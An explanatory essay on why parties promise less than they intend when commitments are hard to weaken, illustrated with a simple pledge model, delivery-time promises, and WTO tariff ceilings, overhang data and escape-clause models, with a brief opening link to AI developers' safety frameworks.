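# Promising less than you intend: slack in commitments that are hard to weaken

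## Why a party might promise less than it intends

Under-pledging means deliberately committing in public to less than one intends to do, to leave slack for later. Governments can do this when they sign treaties, companies when they publish targets, and shops when they quote a delivery date. Whether they have a reason to do so depends largely on what happens if they later want to weaken the commitment. A party that can freely revise its promise risks little by promising a lot, but one that can only strengthen it will be held to at least what it first promised, so it may start cautiously.

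This question now has practical importance for AI developers. Several of them publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. If critics and regulators treat every weakening of a framework as a broken promise, developers may respond by promising less. The history of older kinds of commitment helps in judging how likely that is.

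### Pledge, conduct and slack

A pledge is the level of conduct that a party states publicly and that others can hold it to, by law or by reputation. Intended conduct is what the party expects to do when it makes the pledge, and actual conduct is what it does. Slack is how far the pledge falls short of either one. Suppose a print shop expects a photo book to take four days to reach the customer, promises six, and delivers in three. The slack is two days against the shop's intention and three against the outcome. Outsiders usually see only the three-day gap, but the two-day gap would show that the shop was being careful. Over-pledging is promising more than one will or can do, as the shop would if it promised two days while expecting four.

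Retailers face this choice when they quote delivery times. In *Sooner or Later?*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2021) worked with an online seller of photo products that changed the delivery time shown on its website without changing the actual delivery speed. Over 212,340 transactions, promising delivery one day faster raised sales by 0.73% and profits by 2.0%, while promising it one day slower had similar effects in the opposite direction. The faster promise also led to more product returns and fewer repeat customers. By contrast, *Strategic Expectation Setting of Delivery Time on Marketplaces* reports that deliberately conservative estimates increased future demand by more than they reduced current demand. Whether a cautious promise is better depends on how much business a bolder one would bring in and how much would be lost by disappointing customers.

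### How hard a promise is to weaken

A one-way rule is a rule, or a strong expectation, that a party may tighten a commitment but not loosen it. The strictest are laws that forbid weakening a commitment, while the loosest rely only on the embarrassment of doing so in public. A party's revision cost is whatever it loses by weakening a commitment, in penalties, compensation or reputation.

Tariff ceilings at the World Trade Organization (WTO) lie between these ends. A member may charge less than its ceiling whenever it likes. Charging more breaks the rules, yet governments sometimes do it. *Navigating through Tariff Waters*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of the United States and China, whose trade-war duties on each other exceeded both countries' ceilings. A commitment that is "hard to weaken" can therefore usually still be weakened, but with harmful consequences for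 the party that does it.

Parties often also have a say in how much a violation would hurt them. Guzman, a scholar of international law, lists devices with which states can make an agreement more credible, such as making it a treaty, sending disputes to a tribunal or similar body, and setting up monitoring. Each makes a violation worse for the state that commits it, and states routinely leave them out. In *Enforcing International Law*, the political scientist David Victor writes that countries that feared strong enforcement of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, would consent only to a soft procedure.

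A government that worries about missing a target can protect itself without lowering the target, so the size of its pledge alone does not show how cautious it is. It can ask for an escape clause, which permits departure from the commitment under stated conditions, or make a conditional pledge, which applies only if others act or pay. It can also stay out of the agreement altogether. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in part because the protocol's emission targets were legally binding, according to the Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter*.

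### A simple model

A small model makes the trade-off precise. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers describe no real case.

An agency has to announce how many inspections it will carry out next year. It earns credit *b* for each inspection it promises, in funding or public approval, and pays *c* for each inspection by which it falls short. The number it will manage, *x*, is uncertain when it makes the announcement. If it pledges *p*, its expected payoff is

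b·p − c·E[max(p − x, 0)]

Here E is the average over all possible values of *x*, and max(p − x, 0) is the shortfall, which is zero when the agency meets its pledge.

Consider what happens if the agency raises the pledge by one. It gains *b* for certain. It loses *c* only if it turns out unable to reach the higher figure, and the chance of that is the probability that *x* lies below *p*. The increase is worth making as long as *b* is larger than *c* times this probability, so the agency stops at the pledge where

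Pr(x < p) = b/c

Suppose *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 100, with a mean of 80, and *b* is 1. The pledge is then 60 + 40/*c*, as long as *c* is at least 1.

| Cost of each missing unit (c) | Pledge | Chance of falling short | Slack against the mean of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | −20 |
| 2 | 80 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 25% | 10 |
| 8 | 65 | 12.5% | 15 |

When *c* is 4, the agency promises 70 inspections although it expects to make 80. Doubling the penalty lowers the pledge to 65. When *c* is 1, the pledge rises to 100, the most the agency could possibly manage. Below 1, the penalty no longer limits the pledge, because the agency gains more by promising another inspection than it would lose even if it were certain to miss it. The model therefore also predicts over-pledging when the penalty is low. In this example, the agency leaves slack only when *c* is above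 2, meaning that the penalty for a missing inspection is more than twice the benefit of a promised one.

Uncertainty widens the gap between what a party pledges and what it expects to do, whether the pledge is too low or too high. If the agency knew that it would manage between 75 and 85 inspections, a *c* of 4 would lead it to pledge 77.5, with slack of 2.5 instead of 10. With a *c* of 1, it would pledge 85 instead of 100. Under a stiff penalty, a party that can forecast its own conduct well therefore has little reason to pledge much less than it expects to do.

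Shopkeepers use the same arithmetic to decide how much stock to order. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare course note, a seller of Christmas ornaments loses $15 on each one left over and forgoes $25 on each one it could have sold but did not stock. The seller keeps adding to the order until the chance of selling one more drops below 15/(15 + 25), or 0.375. *Real-Time Delivery Time Forecasting and Promising in Online Retailing* applies the idea to promises. It forecasts the distribution of possible delivery times for an order, then chooses which time to promise by taking the costs into account.

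The model assumes that the agency gains nothing from inspections beyond its pledge, *p*. Experiments by Nicholas Epley and Ayelet Gneezy, summarised in Chicago Booth's *You Are a Work in Progress*, give this some support, though they involved small stakes between strangers. They paired 60 students, who earned money for each puzzle solved, with volunteers who had promised to solve ten of the puzzles. The experimenters told some volunteers to solve five, some ten and some 15. Students were less happy with a broken promise than with a kept one, but an exceeded promise made them no happier, and they did not think that the volunteers who did more than promised had worked harder. If a real audience did reward over-delivery, the best pledge would be even lower, since the agency would get some credit for inspections it had not pledged.

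Higher penalties need not mean lower pledges, either. The Carnegie Council commentary notes that a legally binding agreement can make states more ambitious, because each is more confident that the others will act, but also less ambitious, because each fears locking itself into something expensive. Bodansky (2016), writing on the legal character of the Paris climate agreement, calls bindingness a "double-edged sword" for this reason. In the model, binding force can raise *b* along with *c*, and if both double, the pledge stays the same.

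#### What the one-way rule adds

So far the agency has made one pledge and left it unchanged. A one-way rule lets it raise the pledge later. Suppose it earns half its credit when it first announces a pledge and half at mid-year, when it knows *x*. If *x* is higher than the pledge, the agency raises the pledge to *x* and earns the second half of its credit on the higher number. If *x* is lower, it cannot lower the pledge, and it is penalized 4 for each missing inspection.

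A unit added to the first pledge now earns a credit of ½ at once. In the bad case it also earns ½ at mid-year but brings a penalty of 4, which together make a net loss of 3½. The agency stops raising the pledge when the chance of the bad case reaches ½ divided by 3½, or one in seven. This gives a first pledge of about 66, compared with 70 if the pledge were fixed for good. The agency starts lower because it can tighten the pledge later, so it loses only some early credit by waiting. If it could also loosen the pledge freely at mid-year, it would drop to *x* before incurring any penalty and would have no reason to keep its first pledge low.

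#### Ceilings

For some commitments, such as a tariff ceiling, a delivery time or an emissions cap, the stricter promise is the lower number, so a cautious party pledges a higher number than it expects to want. Suppose domestic pressure will lead a government to want a tariff *x*, with every value between 0 and 20% equally likely. The government gains *b* for each point by which it lowers its ceiling *p* and loses *c* for each point by which its tariff later exceeds that ceiling. The condition becomes Pr(x > p) = b/c. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 4, the ceiling is 15%, five points above the average tariff the government expects to want. If *c* is 8, the ceiling is 17.5%.

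In trade policy, this slack is called tariff overhang, binding overhang or, among trade officials, water. Beshkar, Bond and Rho (2015), in *Tariff binding and overhang*, define it as the amount by which a country's bound tariff, the ceiling it has accepted, exceeds the tariff it applies.

### Other causes of slack

Hedging is only one of several causes of a gap between promise and performance, and telling them apart takes evidence about timing, intentions and penalties.

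**Later improvement.** A party may pledge exactly what it means to do and then do better. Bacchetta and Piermartini (2011), in *The Value of Bindings*, report that WTO members have added water to their tariffs since the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the organisation, by cutting the tariffs they charge without lowering the ceilings to match. Slack from hedging exists from the first day, while slack from improvement starts near zero and grows, so the timing of the gap helps distinguish them. Beshkar and colleagues found applied tariffs already below the ceiling on most product lines just after the WTO agreement, so later improvement cannot explain all the slack. A gap that grows over time may still reflect hedging, since a party may decline to lock in an improvement because it might want to reverse it.

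Negotiators may keep a pledge loose as a bargaining chip for the next round. The rules of a negotiation can also reward loose pledges. Bacchetta and Piermartini recount that in the Uruguay Round, developing countries received credit towards the negotiating target for accepting ceilings that were sometimes far above the tariffs they charged. If bargaining explains the slack, it should be largest where other parties most want a concession, and it should disappear once they offer enough in return. If the slack is a hedge, it should instead grow with the party's own uncertainty. Beshkar and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found higher ceilings in politically less stable countries, which fits a demand for flexibility, though such countries also differ in many other ways.

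A party may promise less than it achieves because it does not know what it can do. Across many such parties, some pledges should prove too high and others too low, with no overall tendency towards caution, and the errors should shrink with experience. Hedging makes pledges cautious overall, and more so where the penalty for falling short is greater. Private forecasts are the best evidence where researchers can get them. If a ministry privately projected 80 but pledged 70, it expected to exceed its pledge. If it projected and pledged 70 but achieved 80, it probably did not know how much it could do.

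Some parties promise little because they intend to do little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that states keep most treaties because most treaties ask only modest departures from what the states would have done anyway. They compare this to school orchestras that have less time to rehearse but still make few mistakes because they play Haydn instead of Mahler. Victor gives the example of the 1985 Sulphur Protocol, an early European agreement on acid rain, which gave countries eight years to cut sulphur dioxide emissions 30% from 1980 levels. Several had complied almost as soon as it was signed, because they were already regulating the gas to clean up city air.

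We can distinguish hedging from a lack of ambition by comparing a party's pledge with what it privately planned and with what it would have done without any agreement. Downs and colleagues use "depth of cooperation" for the gap between what a treaty requires and what parties would have done without it, and they concede that any estimate of it is crude. A hedger may plan a real change and promise only part of it, whereas an unambitious party plans no change, so its promise can match its plan exactly without achieving anything.

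The two explanations also predict different effects of stronger enforcement. If treaties are shallow because enforcement is weak, tougher enforcement would make deeper ones possible. In a worked example by Downs and colleagues, where tariffs are 100% without a treaty, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain one deeper than about 37%. If parties are hedging, they should pledge less as the penalty rises. Both effects can occur at once, in which case the response to a change in enforcement shows only which is stronger.

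**Copying others.** A party may copy a neighbour's pledge or adopt a figure that a whole group could accept. The political scientist Arild Underdal, whom Victor cites, described the group case as the "law of the least ambitious program", under which the common commitment goes no further than the most reluctant member will accept. The Sulphur Protocol set the same 30% cut for countries in very different positions, so those that had gone furthest on their own had slack without seeking it. Signs of copying include identical figures, borrowed wording, and followers who revise their pledges when a leader does. A copied pledge also does not vary with the party's own prospects, whereas a hedger's would.

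The most informative evidence on all five causes would come from a case where pledges became harder to weaken and nothing else changed. If parties were hedging, they would pledge less without planning to do less, and none of the rival causes would produce that combination. Such cases are rare, and a harsher rule may also drive away the most nervous parties, making those who remain look bolder than the original group.

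How often parties miss their pledges also gives some evidence of why they left slack. In the model, a party that hedges accepts a one-in-four chance of falling short when *c* is 4 and a one-in-eight chance when *c* is 8. So if hedging is the main cause of slack, some parties should still miss their pledges unless the penalty is very large. Victor notes that compliance with binding environmental agreements is high and often perfect, even though formal penalties are rare. That pattern is more consistent with parties making easy commitments than with hedging.

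### Low pledges and withheld performance

Under-pledging is different from holding back effort to keep the next target low, though the two are easy to confuse. A sales team that can sell 80 units under-pledges if it promises 70 and sells 80, and the slack of ten units is visible to everyone. If it promises 70 and stops there because its manager sets next year's target from this year's result, it has withheld performance. Its measured slack is then zero, but the company loses ten sales that it would have made in the first case.

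Withheld sales should return if next year's target no longer depends on this year's result, but that change should not affect the cautious promise. Making a pledge easier to revise should raise the promise without affecting withheld sales.

Promising less than it intends can still lead a party to deliver less than it could. A party that promises little and delivers a lot shows its audience what it can do, and if the audience then demands a pledge to match, the party has a reason to deliver less next time. Bacchetta and Piermartini relate a version of this from the economist Kyle Bagwell. A government under little domestic pressure could charge a tariff below its ceiling, but doing so would show its trading partners that it faces little pressure and would be unlikely to retaliate if they cheated. It may therefore keep the tariff at the ceiling, and an observer measuring overhang would find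 none.

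## Tariff ceilings set above the tariffs countries charge

Tariffs are a good place to look for under-pledging because governments publish both the maximum tariff they promise and the tariff they charge, as percentages for each product. Each WTO member files a schedule that lists its ceiling, called the bound rate or binding, for each product. The applied rate is the tariff a member normally charges on imports from other members, excluding any lower rates it grants under free trade agreements.

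### What it costs to raise a ceiling

A government that wants to charge a higher tariff than its binding allows can raise the binding under Article XXVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that the WTO now administers. According to the text in the WTO's *Article XXVIII Modification of Schedules*, a window for changes opens every three years. A member can also reserve the right to act between windows, or ask for permission in special circumstances. It then has to negotiate with the country to which it first granted the concession and with the product's main supplier, and consult any other country that has a significant share of the market.

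The member usually compensates the affected countries by lowering tariffs on other products, so that the overall bargain stays about as favourable to trade as before. If the talks fail, the member may raise its ceiling anyway. The affected countries then have six months to withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions" of their own, which in practice means raising tariffs on a similar amount of the member's exports. Under a note to the article, neither compensation nor retaliation should exceed the concession the member is taking back. The WTO's rules are stricter when a member replaces an unlimited concession with a tariff quota, which allows only a fixed volume in at the low rate. In that case, compensation should exceed the trade actually affected.

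Revising a ceiling is therefore difficult but possible, and members sometimes do it. The WTO's *Factual Report on the Status of Renegotiations under Article XXVIII* (2026) counts 58 renegotiations begun or concluded since 1995. Canada reopened a single ceiling, on milk protein, in 2007, and five countries claimed an interest before the parties settled. The European Union reopened its ceiling on bananas in 2004, and ten countries claimed an interest. Larger changes can take years. Armenia asked in 2014 to renegotiate 7,036 tariff lines, the individual product entries in a schedule, and the talks were still open in February 2026.

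Fifty-eight is a small number for an organisation with more than 160 members. The procedure may be too burdensome to use often, or most members may have so much room under their ceilings that they seldom need it. The EU, which has almost no room, accounts for at least eight of the 58, including cases on garlic, rice, butter and poultry. That fits the second explanation, although the EU is also a very large importer with many farm products to protect.

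Slack can also help a country compensate its trading partners when it renegotiates a ceiling. According to the notes to Article XXVIII, a country with low ceilings on most products has less to offer as compensation. A country with high ceilings can offer to lower one that was not constraining it, provided its partners value the added certainty.

### How large the gaps are

The table uses *World Tariff Profiles 2025* (2025), a yearbook from the WTO and two trade bodies linked to the United Nations, ITC and UNCTAD. The applied tariffs are from 2024, and the averages give every product equal weight, regardless of how much of it a country imports.

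| Economy | Average ceiling (%) | Average tariff charged (%) | Gap (points) | Products with a ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50.8 | 16.2 | 34.6 | 74.3 |
| Brazil | 31.4 | 12.0 | 19.4 | 100 |
| China | 10.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 100 |
| European Union | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 100 |
| United States | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 100 |

India's gap is approximate. About a quarter of its product categories have no ceiling, so its average ceiling and average tariff cover different goods, and the yearbook warns against comparing them in such cases. The comparison is cleaner for Brazil, whose highest ceiling on any product is 55% and whose highest tariff is 35%, so a product with the top ceiling has at least 20 percentage points of slack.

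In India the gap is widest for farm goods. The WTO's *India* profile puts the average farm ceiling at 113.1% and the average farm tariff in 2022 at 39.6%. About a third of India's farm ceilings are above 100%, but only 2.3% of the farm tariffs it charged were that high.

Exporters dislike this slack. In a March 2026 report, summarised in DT Next's *US report flags high import duties, non-tariff barriers in India* (2026), the US Trade Representative complains that India can change its tariffs "at any time", which creates uncertainty for American farmers and firms. India replies that its duties comply with WTO rules, and both statements can be true because the rules permit the slack.

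A loose ceiling still has some value to exporters because it limits how high the tariff can rise. Beshkar and colleagues cite theoretical work by Sala, Schröder and Yalcin, who found that a ceiling well above the current tariff can draw more exporters into a market by reducing their risk.

### Where the high ceilings came from

Most of these ceilings date from the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994. *Tariff Negotiations and Renegotiations under the GATT and the WTO* explains that the round required members to take part in tariff negotiations, because every member had to have a schedule. Many developing countries had previously set ceilings on few of their tariffs, and now had to set them for a wide range of products. In agriculture, governments also had to convert import quotas and similar barriers into tariffs. Where a developing country had no existing ceiling on a farm product, it could propose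 one. Many chose high ceilings, which left them room to raise tariffs if an unforeseen need arose. As the previous section noted, they also received negotiating credit for ceilings far above the tariffs they charged.

Some countries' ceilings vary little across products. Bolivia's average and maximum ceilings are both 40%, while it charges tariffs at nine different rates that average 11.8%. Tanzania has set ceilings on only 14% of its products, all at 120%, and its tariffs average 14.2% across all goods. Kuwait's ceilings average 98%, while its tariffs average 4.7%.

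A government that had estimated its future needs for each product would be unlikely to choose the same ceiling for nearly all of them. These ceilings look more like blanket insurance, or the easiest way to complete a compulsory negotiation, though it is impossible to tell which from the schedules alone.

### A model of discipline and flexibility

Beshkar and colleagues modeled why countries would sign an agreement with slack in it. In their model, an importing government cares about its consumers, its tariff revenue and its producers, but gives extra weight, θ, to the profits of producers that compete with imports. This weight represents political pressure and changes with the political climate, so nobody knows it when the countries sign. Later, the importing government learns it but its trading partners do not.

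With no agreement, the government would charge

t = (ηω + θ) / (η − θ)

Here ω is the country's market power, or how far its tariffs can push down the price foreign exporters receive. For a tiny importer, ω is close to zero, because exporters can sell elsewhere at the going price. The term η reflects how much economic waste a tariff causes at home for each dollar it transfers to protected producers. The tariff rises with both pressure and market power.

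Exporters bear part of the harm. If the two countries chose the tariff together and both knew θ, they would set it at θ/(η − θ), which doesn't depend on market power. Suppose η is 2, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. The government would then charge 22.2% on its own, but the countries would agree on 11.1%. The government wants the extra 11.1 percentage points only because foreigners pay for them.

If the agreement set a different tariff for each level of pressure, it would have to rely on the importing government's reports, because partners cannot observe the pressure. The government would always report whatever level let it charge the tariff it wanted. A ceiling avoids this problem because it requires no report. The government charges its preferred tariff when that is below the ceiling, and charges the ceiling when it would prefer a higher tariff. Lowering the ceiling protects exporters better but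 leaves the government less room to raise tariffs when pressure is high.

The best ceiling, t_B, satisfies

η · t_B / (1 + t_B) = E[θ | the government is at the ceiling]

The left side is the waste caused by giving protected producers one more dollar. The right side is the average political value of that dollar when the government's tariff is at the ceiling, since raising the ceiling changes nothing in other cases.

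The best ceiling is lower for a country with more market power. Such a country wants a fairly high tariff even when political pressure is mild, so it reaches any given ceiling more often. Many of the times it would use a higher ceiling are therefore times of mild pressure, when protection brings little benefit but still hurts foreign exporters.

To illustrate how strong the effect can be, suppose η is 2 and θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.4.

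| Market power (ω) | Best ceiling | How often the tariff is at the ceiling | Average slack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | Almost never | 13.4 |
| 0.05 | 18.8% | 42% | 4.1 |
| 0.10 | 12.5% | 89% | 0.1 |
| 0.12 | 11.1% | Always | 0 |

If a country has no market power, its tariffs do not hurt foreign exporters, so the best ceiling is the highest tariff its government could ever want. Above a certain level of market power, the harm to exporters outweighs the benefit of flexibility, and the government always sets its tariff at the ceiling.

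Uncertainty about political pressure, by contrast, raises the best ceiling, because a government needs room to raise tariffs when pressure is high. If θ could vary only between 0.1 and 0.3, the average pressure would be the same, but the best ceiling for a country with ω of 0.05 would drop from 18.8% to 11.8%.

This resembles the hedging described in the previous section, except that no party chooses its pledge alone. The ceiling is the one that makes the two countries best off together, and neither ever breaks it. Trading partners would agree to grant this slack, so it isn't something a cautious government holds back from them. The model therefore doesn't show whether stiffer penalties lead to looser ceilings.

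### What the tariff data show

To test the model, Beshkar and colleagues collected the 2007 tariffs of 108 WTO members, covering more than 4,000 product categories for each member. They chose 2007 because most original members had finished phasing in their commitments and the financial crisis had not yet disturbed trade policy.

The applied tariff was below the ceiling on 53% of the 412,013 tariff lines, exactly at it on 15% and above it on 3%. The other 29% had no ceiling. The average ceiling was 28.9% and the average tariff 8.8%. But the lines exactly at the ceiling carried 51% of imports, while those below it carried 28%. In the median country, 5% of lines were at the ceiling, while in the United States, the EU and Japan nearly all were.

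The researchers then estimated how the ceiling on a product varied with the country's market power, measured by either its share of world imports of the product or an estimate of how strongly foreign supply responds to price. They also included an index of political instability from the Economist Intelligence Unit and allowed for differences between broad product groups.

A high tariff reduces imports, so a low import share could go with a high ceiling even if market power had no effect on what countries negotiated. The researchers therefore predicted each import share from information that the product's own tariff should not affect, such as whether the good is a standard commodity or comes in many varieties, and how much market power the country has in similar products. Using these predictions roughly doubled the estimated effect of market power.

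In the researchers' preferred estimate, moving from the median import share to the 75th percentile lowers the ceiling by about 4.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average ceiling. Slack also shrinks as market power grows. The model predicts that market power no longer affects the ceiling once a country always charges the ceiling rate. The researchers found no significant relationship between the two among tariff lines that had been at the ceiling every year since 1995, but a clear one among the rest.

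The paper also compares whole countries and finds that larger economies have less slack, but it overstates the effect. Its published coefficient implies that doubling a typical country's GDP would raise the share of tariff lines at the ceiling only from about 5% to 6%, whereas the paper states that a 10% rise in GDP would double that share. Size alone leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained.

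Political instability matters more for the hedging explanation, because the study uses it as a proxy for uncertainty. In the simpler regressions on the full sample, each extra point on the ten-point index is associated with a ceiling 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points higher and with 1.8 to 2.6 points more slack. However, the researchers acknowledge that the index cannot distinguish countries where pressure swings widely from those where it is always high, and only wide swings are a reason to hedge.

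The result is also weak among the 74 developing countries, where it should be clearest. In this group, an extra point of instability is associated with a ceiling only about one percentage point higher, and the margin of error includes zero. Much of the full-sample relationship may therefore come from differences between rich and poor countries. The market power result holds among developing countries, though the estimate is smaller.

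### Other explanations for the slack

Economists have several other accounts of why trade agreements use ceilings, and not all of them predict slack. Amador and Bagwell (2013), whose theory Beshkar and colleagues build on, asked more generally which tariffs an agreement should let a government choose from when that government knows more than its partners about the pressure it faces. The agreement could allow 5% and 20% but nothing in between. Amador and Bagwell found conditions under which a simple cap does better than any other such restriction. Their theory explains why agreements use ceilings, and Beshkar and colleagues added differences between countries and sectors to predict how high each ceiling should be.

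In Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare's model, a government may want a trade agreement to protect it from its own lobbies, because firms invest too much in a sheltered industry if they expect to win protection later. Letting the government set tariffs below the ceiling reduces this overinvestment. But in the model the government always charges the full ceiling, so the theory cannot by itself explain why countries charge less than their ceilings allow.

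Horn, Maggi and Staiger stress how hard it is to write the agreement. A contract that gave the right tariff for every circumstance would be impossibly long, while a ceiling is simple to write. Bargaining also takes effort, and an exporter gains little from a lower ceiling in a very small market, so its government may not bother to ask for one.

This last possibility matters for the main finding because it would also lead to high ceilings where import shares are small. In the model, a small importer gets a loose ceiling because its tariffs do little harm to others. If bargaining takes substantial effort, it may get one because nobody tried to negotiate a lower ceiling. The regressions cannot easily separate these explanations, since few exporters will fight a tariff that does little harm.

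Under WTO rules, a tariff cut negotiated with one exporting country normally applies to all of them, so each has an incentive to wait for another to offer concessions in return for it. Ludema and Mayda argue that this free riding is worst where many countries export the product. Beshkar and colleagues checked this theory by adding a measure of exporter concentration to their analysis, and the link between market power and lower ceilings remained. However, their estimate of how concentration changes that link has the opposite sign from the one Ludema and Mayda's theory predicts. They attribute this to differences in how the two studies measure tariffs and market power.

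The effect of bargaining is much clearer in the difference between founding members and later joiners. A country that joins after 1995 must first satisfy the existing members, who can demand low ceilings as a condition of entry. Beshkar and colleagues found significantly lower ceilings among newer members. Some of those countries were still phasing in their commitments, which affects how close their tariffs were to the ceiling but not the ceiling itself.

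The Gulf states share a common external tariff and so charge similar rates, but their ceilings differ widely. Kuwait, an original WTO member, has an average ceiling of 98% and charges an average of 4.7%. Oman joined in 2000 and Saudi Arabia in 2005. WTO, ITC and UNCTAD put Oman's average ceiling at 14.1% and its average tariff at 5.6%, and Saudi Arabia's at 11% and 5.9%. Market size doesn't explain why Oman's ceiling is lower than Kuwait's, because Oman has the smaller economy, though it might explain Saudi Arabia's. All three countries face the same rules on raising a ceiling. The most likely reason for the difference is that Kuwait's trading partners asked for less.

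In the earlier agency model, the tariff evidence is mostly about *b*, the credit for a stronger promise. Small importers gained little by offering low ceilings because few exporters cared, whereas countries that wanted to join later gained a great deal. The formal penalty for exceeding a ceiling is similar for all members. The data are therefore good evidence that parties promise more when others offer something in return, but little direct evidence of how they respond to a harsher penalty.

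### When the slack appeared and whether governments used it

Most tariffs were already below their ceilings just after the WTO agreement. The share was 69% of the more than 92,000 tariff lines in Beshkar and colleagues' 1996 data, and 74% of lines with a ceiling in their 2007 sample. The samples cover different sets of countries and products, so the change between them is uncertain, but later tariff cuts clearly did not create most of the lines with slack. The researchers point out that negotiators could easily have asked countries to bind their tariffs at the rates they were then charging.

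But these counts of tariff lines don't measure how wide the gaps were. Some gaps have widened considerably since 1995, because countries have cut their tariffs while hardly changing their ceilings. India's average tariff on industrial goods fell from 13.5% in 2023 to 10.66% after the 2025–26 budget, according to India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry (2025). India's average ceiling on non-farm goods is 36%, so these cuts account for about three percentage points of the present gap. India did not lower its ceilings to match, perhaps out of caution or because nobody offered anything in return.

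Insurance is a more convincing motive if governments sometimes use it, as India has. India's average tariff rose from 12% in 2010–11 to 13% in 2014–15, as EximGuru's *Indian tariff regime remains complex, average duty rates rising* (2015) reported from a WTO review, and had reached 18.1% by 2022 before falling again. Its average ceiling was about 50%, so it needed no permission and owed no compensation. A ceiling close to 13% would have forced it to renegotiate or break its commitments. But the rise from 13% to 18.1% used only about five of the nearly 38 percentage points available, so the ceiling provided far more insurance than India turned out to need in those years.

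This rise was a gradual policy change, not a response to an emergency. The main estimates cannot show whether governments use their room to raise tariffs in a crisis, because Beshkar and colleagues deliberately chose a year before the financial crisis. They did observe applied tariffs moving both up and down beneath the ceilings between 1995 and 2009, as one would expect if governments valued the flexibility.

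Other countries left themselves too little room on some products. Senegal has bound all of its products at 30% or less, yet its highest tariff is 35%, so it must be above its ceiling on some goods. Benin, Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire have the same average tariff as Senegal, 12%, and the same maximum, because all four belong to a West African customs union with a common tariff. Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire and Cabo Verde opened renegotiations in 2023. Côte d'Ivoire alone listed 1,130 tariff lines, and the WTO still counted the talks as ongoing in February 2026. When these governments set their ceilings in the 1990s, they faced the same kind of uncertainty as Bolivia or Kuwait, and could hardly have known what tariff they would later agree on with their neighbours.

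### The United States above its ceilings

The United States had almost no slack when it raised tariffs in 2025. Its average ceiling was 3.4% and its average tariff was 3.3%, as the model would predict for a country with so much market power. On 5 April 2025 it imposed an additional 10% tariff on nearly all imports, according to *Trump Tariff Implications Strategic Options for Pakistan* (2025), a briefing from Pakistan's federation of chambers of commerce (FPCCI). Adding ten points to the earlier average gives about 13.3%, almost four times the average ceiling. This estimate doesn't account for exempt products or the higher rates that Washington announced for particular countries.

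The United States raised tariffs despite its tight bindings, but it had to exceed its commitments to do so, whereas India could raise its average tariff by five points and remain within the rules. Tariff overhang cannot measure how easily a country can break its commitments. A country with a very large market can threaten its partners with further tariffs if they retaliate, so breaking a promise may harm it less than it would harm a small country.

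That may be another reason large economies have little slack. In the model of Beshkar and colleagues, they accept strict ceilings because their tariffs do the most harm to others. They may also have accepted them more readily because they expected to withstand the consequences of a breach. The overhang data fit both explanations. The United States kept to its ceilings on most products for three decades before 2025, which suggests that the consequences were serious enough to keep breaches from becoming routine.

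## Slack or escape clauses in trade agreements

A government that may need more protection in future can negotiate a ceiling well above its current tariff and change its tariff freely below that ceiling, as India does. Or it can accept a tight ceiling and rely on an escape clause, which lets it exceed the ceiling once it has shown good cause. If the two are substitutes, a government with a workable escape clause should need less slack beneath its ceiling.

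WTO rules offer three main escapes. Safeguards allow extra tariffs when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. Anti-dumping duties apply to goods that foreign firms sell too cheaply, and countervailing duties offset foreign subsidies. Trade economists call all three temporary protection. Escape clauses are older than the GATT. A 1942 agreement between the United States and Mexico had one, and in 1945 Congress pressed President Truman to put one in every later agreement.

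All three require an investigation. According to a trade-law course unit from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), a government can impose an anti-dumping duty only after finding that dumping is occurring and is causing material injury to domestic producers of the same product. Other members can challenge those findings in a WTO dispute. A government with slack can raise its tariff the same week without any of this. However, it must normally apply the higher tariff to imports from every member, whereas an anti-dumping duty can single out one country's exporters, so some governments may prefer the duty even when they have slack.

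### The cap-and-escape model

Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, put both options into one model. As in the earlier model of ceilings, only the importing government knows how much political pressure, θ, it faces, but here it can prove θ to everyone at a verification cost, *c*, which represents the expense and delay of an investigation.

The best agreement divides the possible levels of pressure into as many as three ranges. When pressure is low, the government charges the tariff it prefers, which is below the ceiling. At higher levels it would like to exceed the ceiling but has to stay at it. Above a threshold, θ_M, it pays for an investigation and may then charge θ/(2 − θ), the tariff that is best for the two countries together. The threshold is the level of pressure at which

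W(tariff after escape, θ_M) − W(ceiling, θ_M) = c

where W is the two governments' combined welfare. Below θ_M, an investigation costs more than the countries jointly gain from a higher tariff.

The importing government ignores the harm to foreign exporters, so it would like to use the clause more often than this. The agreement therefore has to rule out some requests that the government would be willing to pay to have investigated. Beshkar and Bond compare this restriction to the WTO's requirement that an injury be serious.

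An escape clause lowers the best ceiling. In the earlier model, the best ceiling depended on the average political pressure when the government was at its ceiling, and the worst emergencies raised that average. With an escape clause, the government deals with emergencies separately, so the average falls and the best ceiling falls with it. A higher verification cost raises the best ceiling, because more emergencies have to fit under it.

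The more market power an importing country has, the more harm slack does to foreigners, so a tight ceiling with an escape clause suits such a country better. This no longer holds when the importer is very large relative to its trading partner, because it then imports too little from that partner for investigations to be worth their cost.

### An illustrative example

Beshkar and Bond give no worked figures, so the numbers here are illustrative ones derived from the paper's equations. Suppose the importing country makes up a fifth of the combined market, the supply parameter for foreign producers is three times the domestic one, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8. The government's preferred tariff then rises from 9% under no pressure to 71% under the most pressure, while the jointly best tariff rises from zero to 67%. The table gives the cost of an investigation as a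 share of what the country would spend importing the product under free trade.

| Cost of verification | Best ceiling | Time below ceiling | Time at ceiling | Time using the escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.25% | 6.4% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.4% | 60% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

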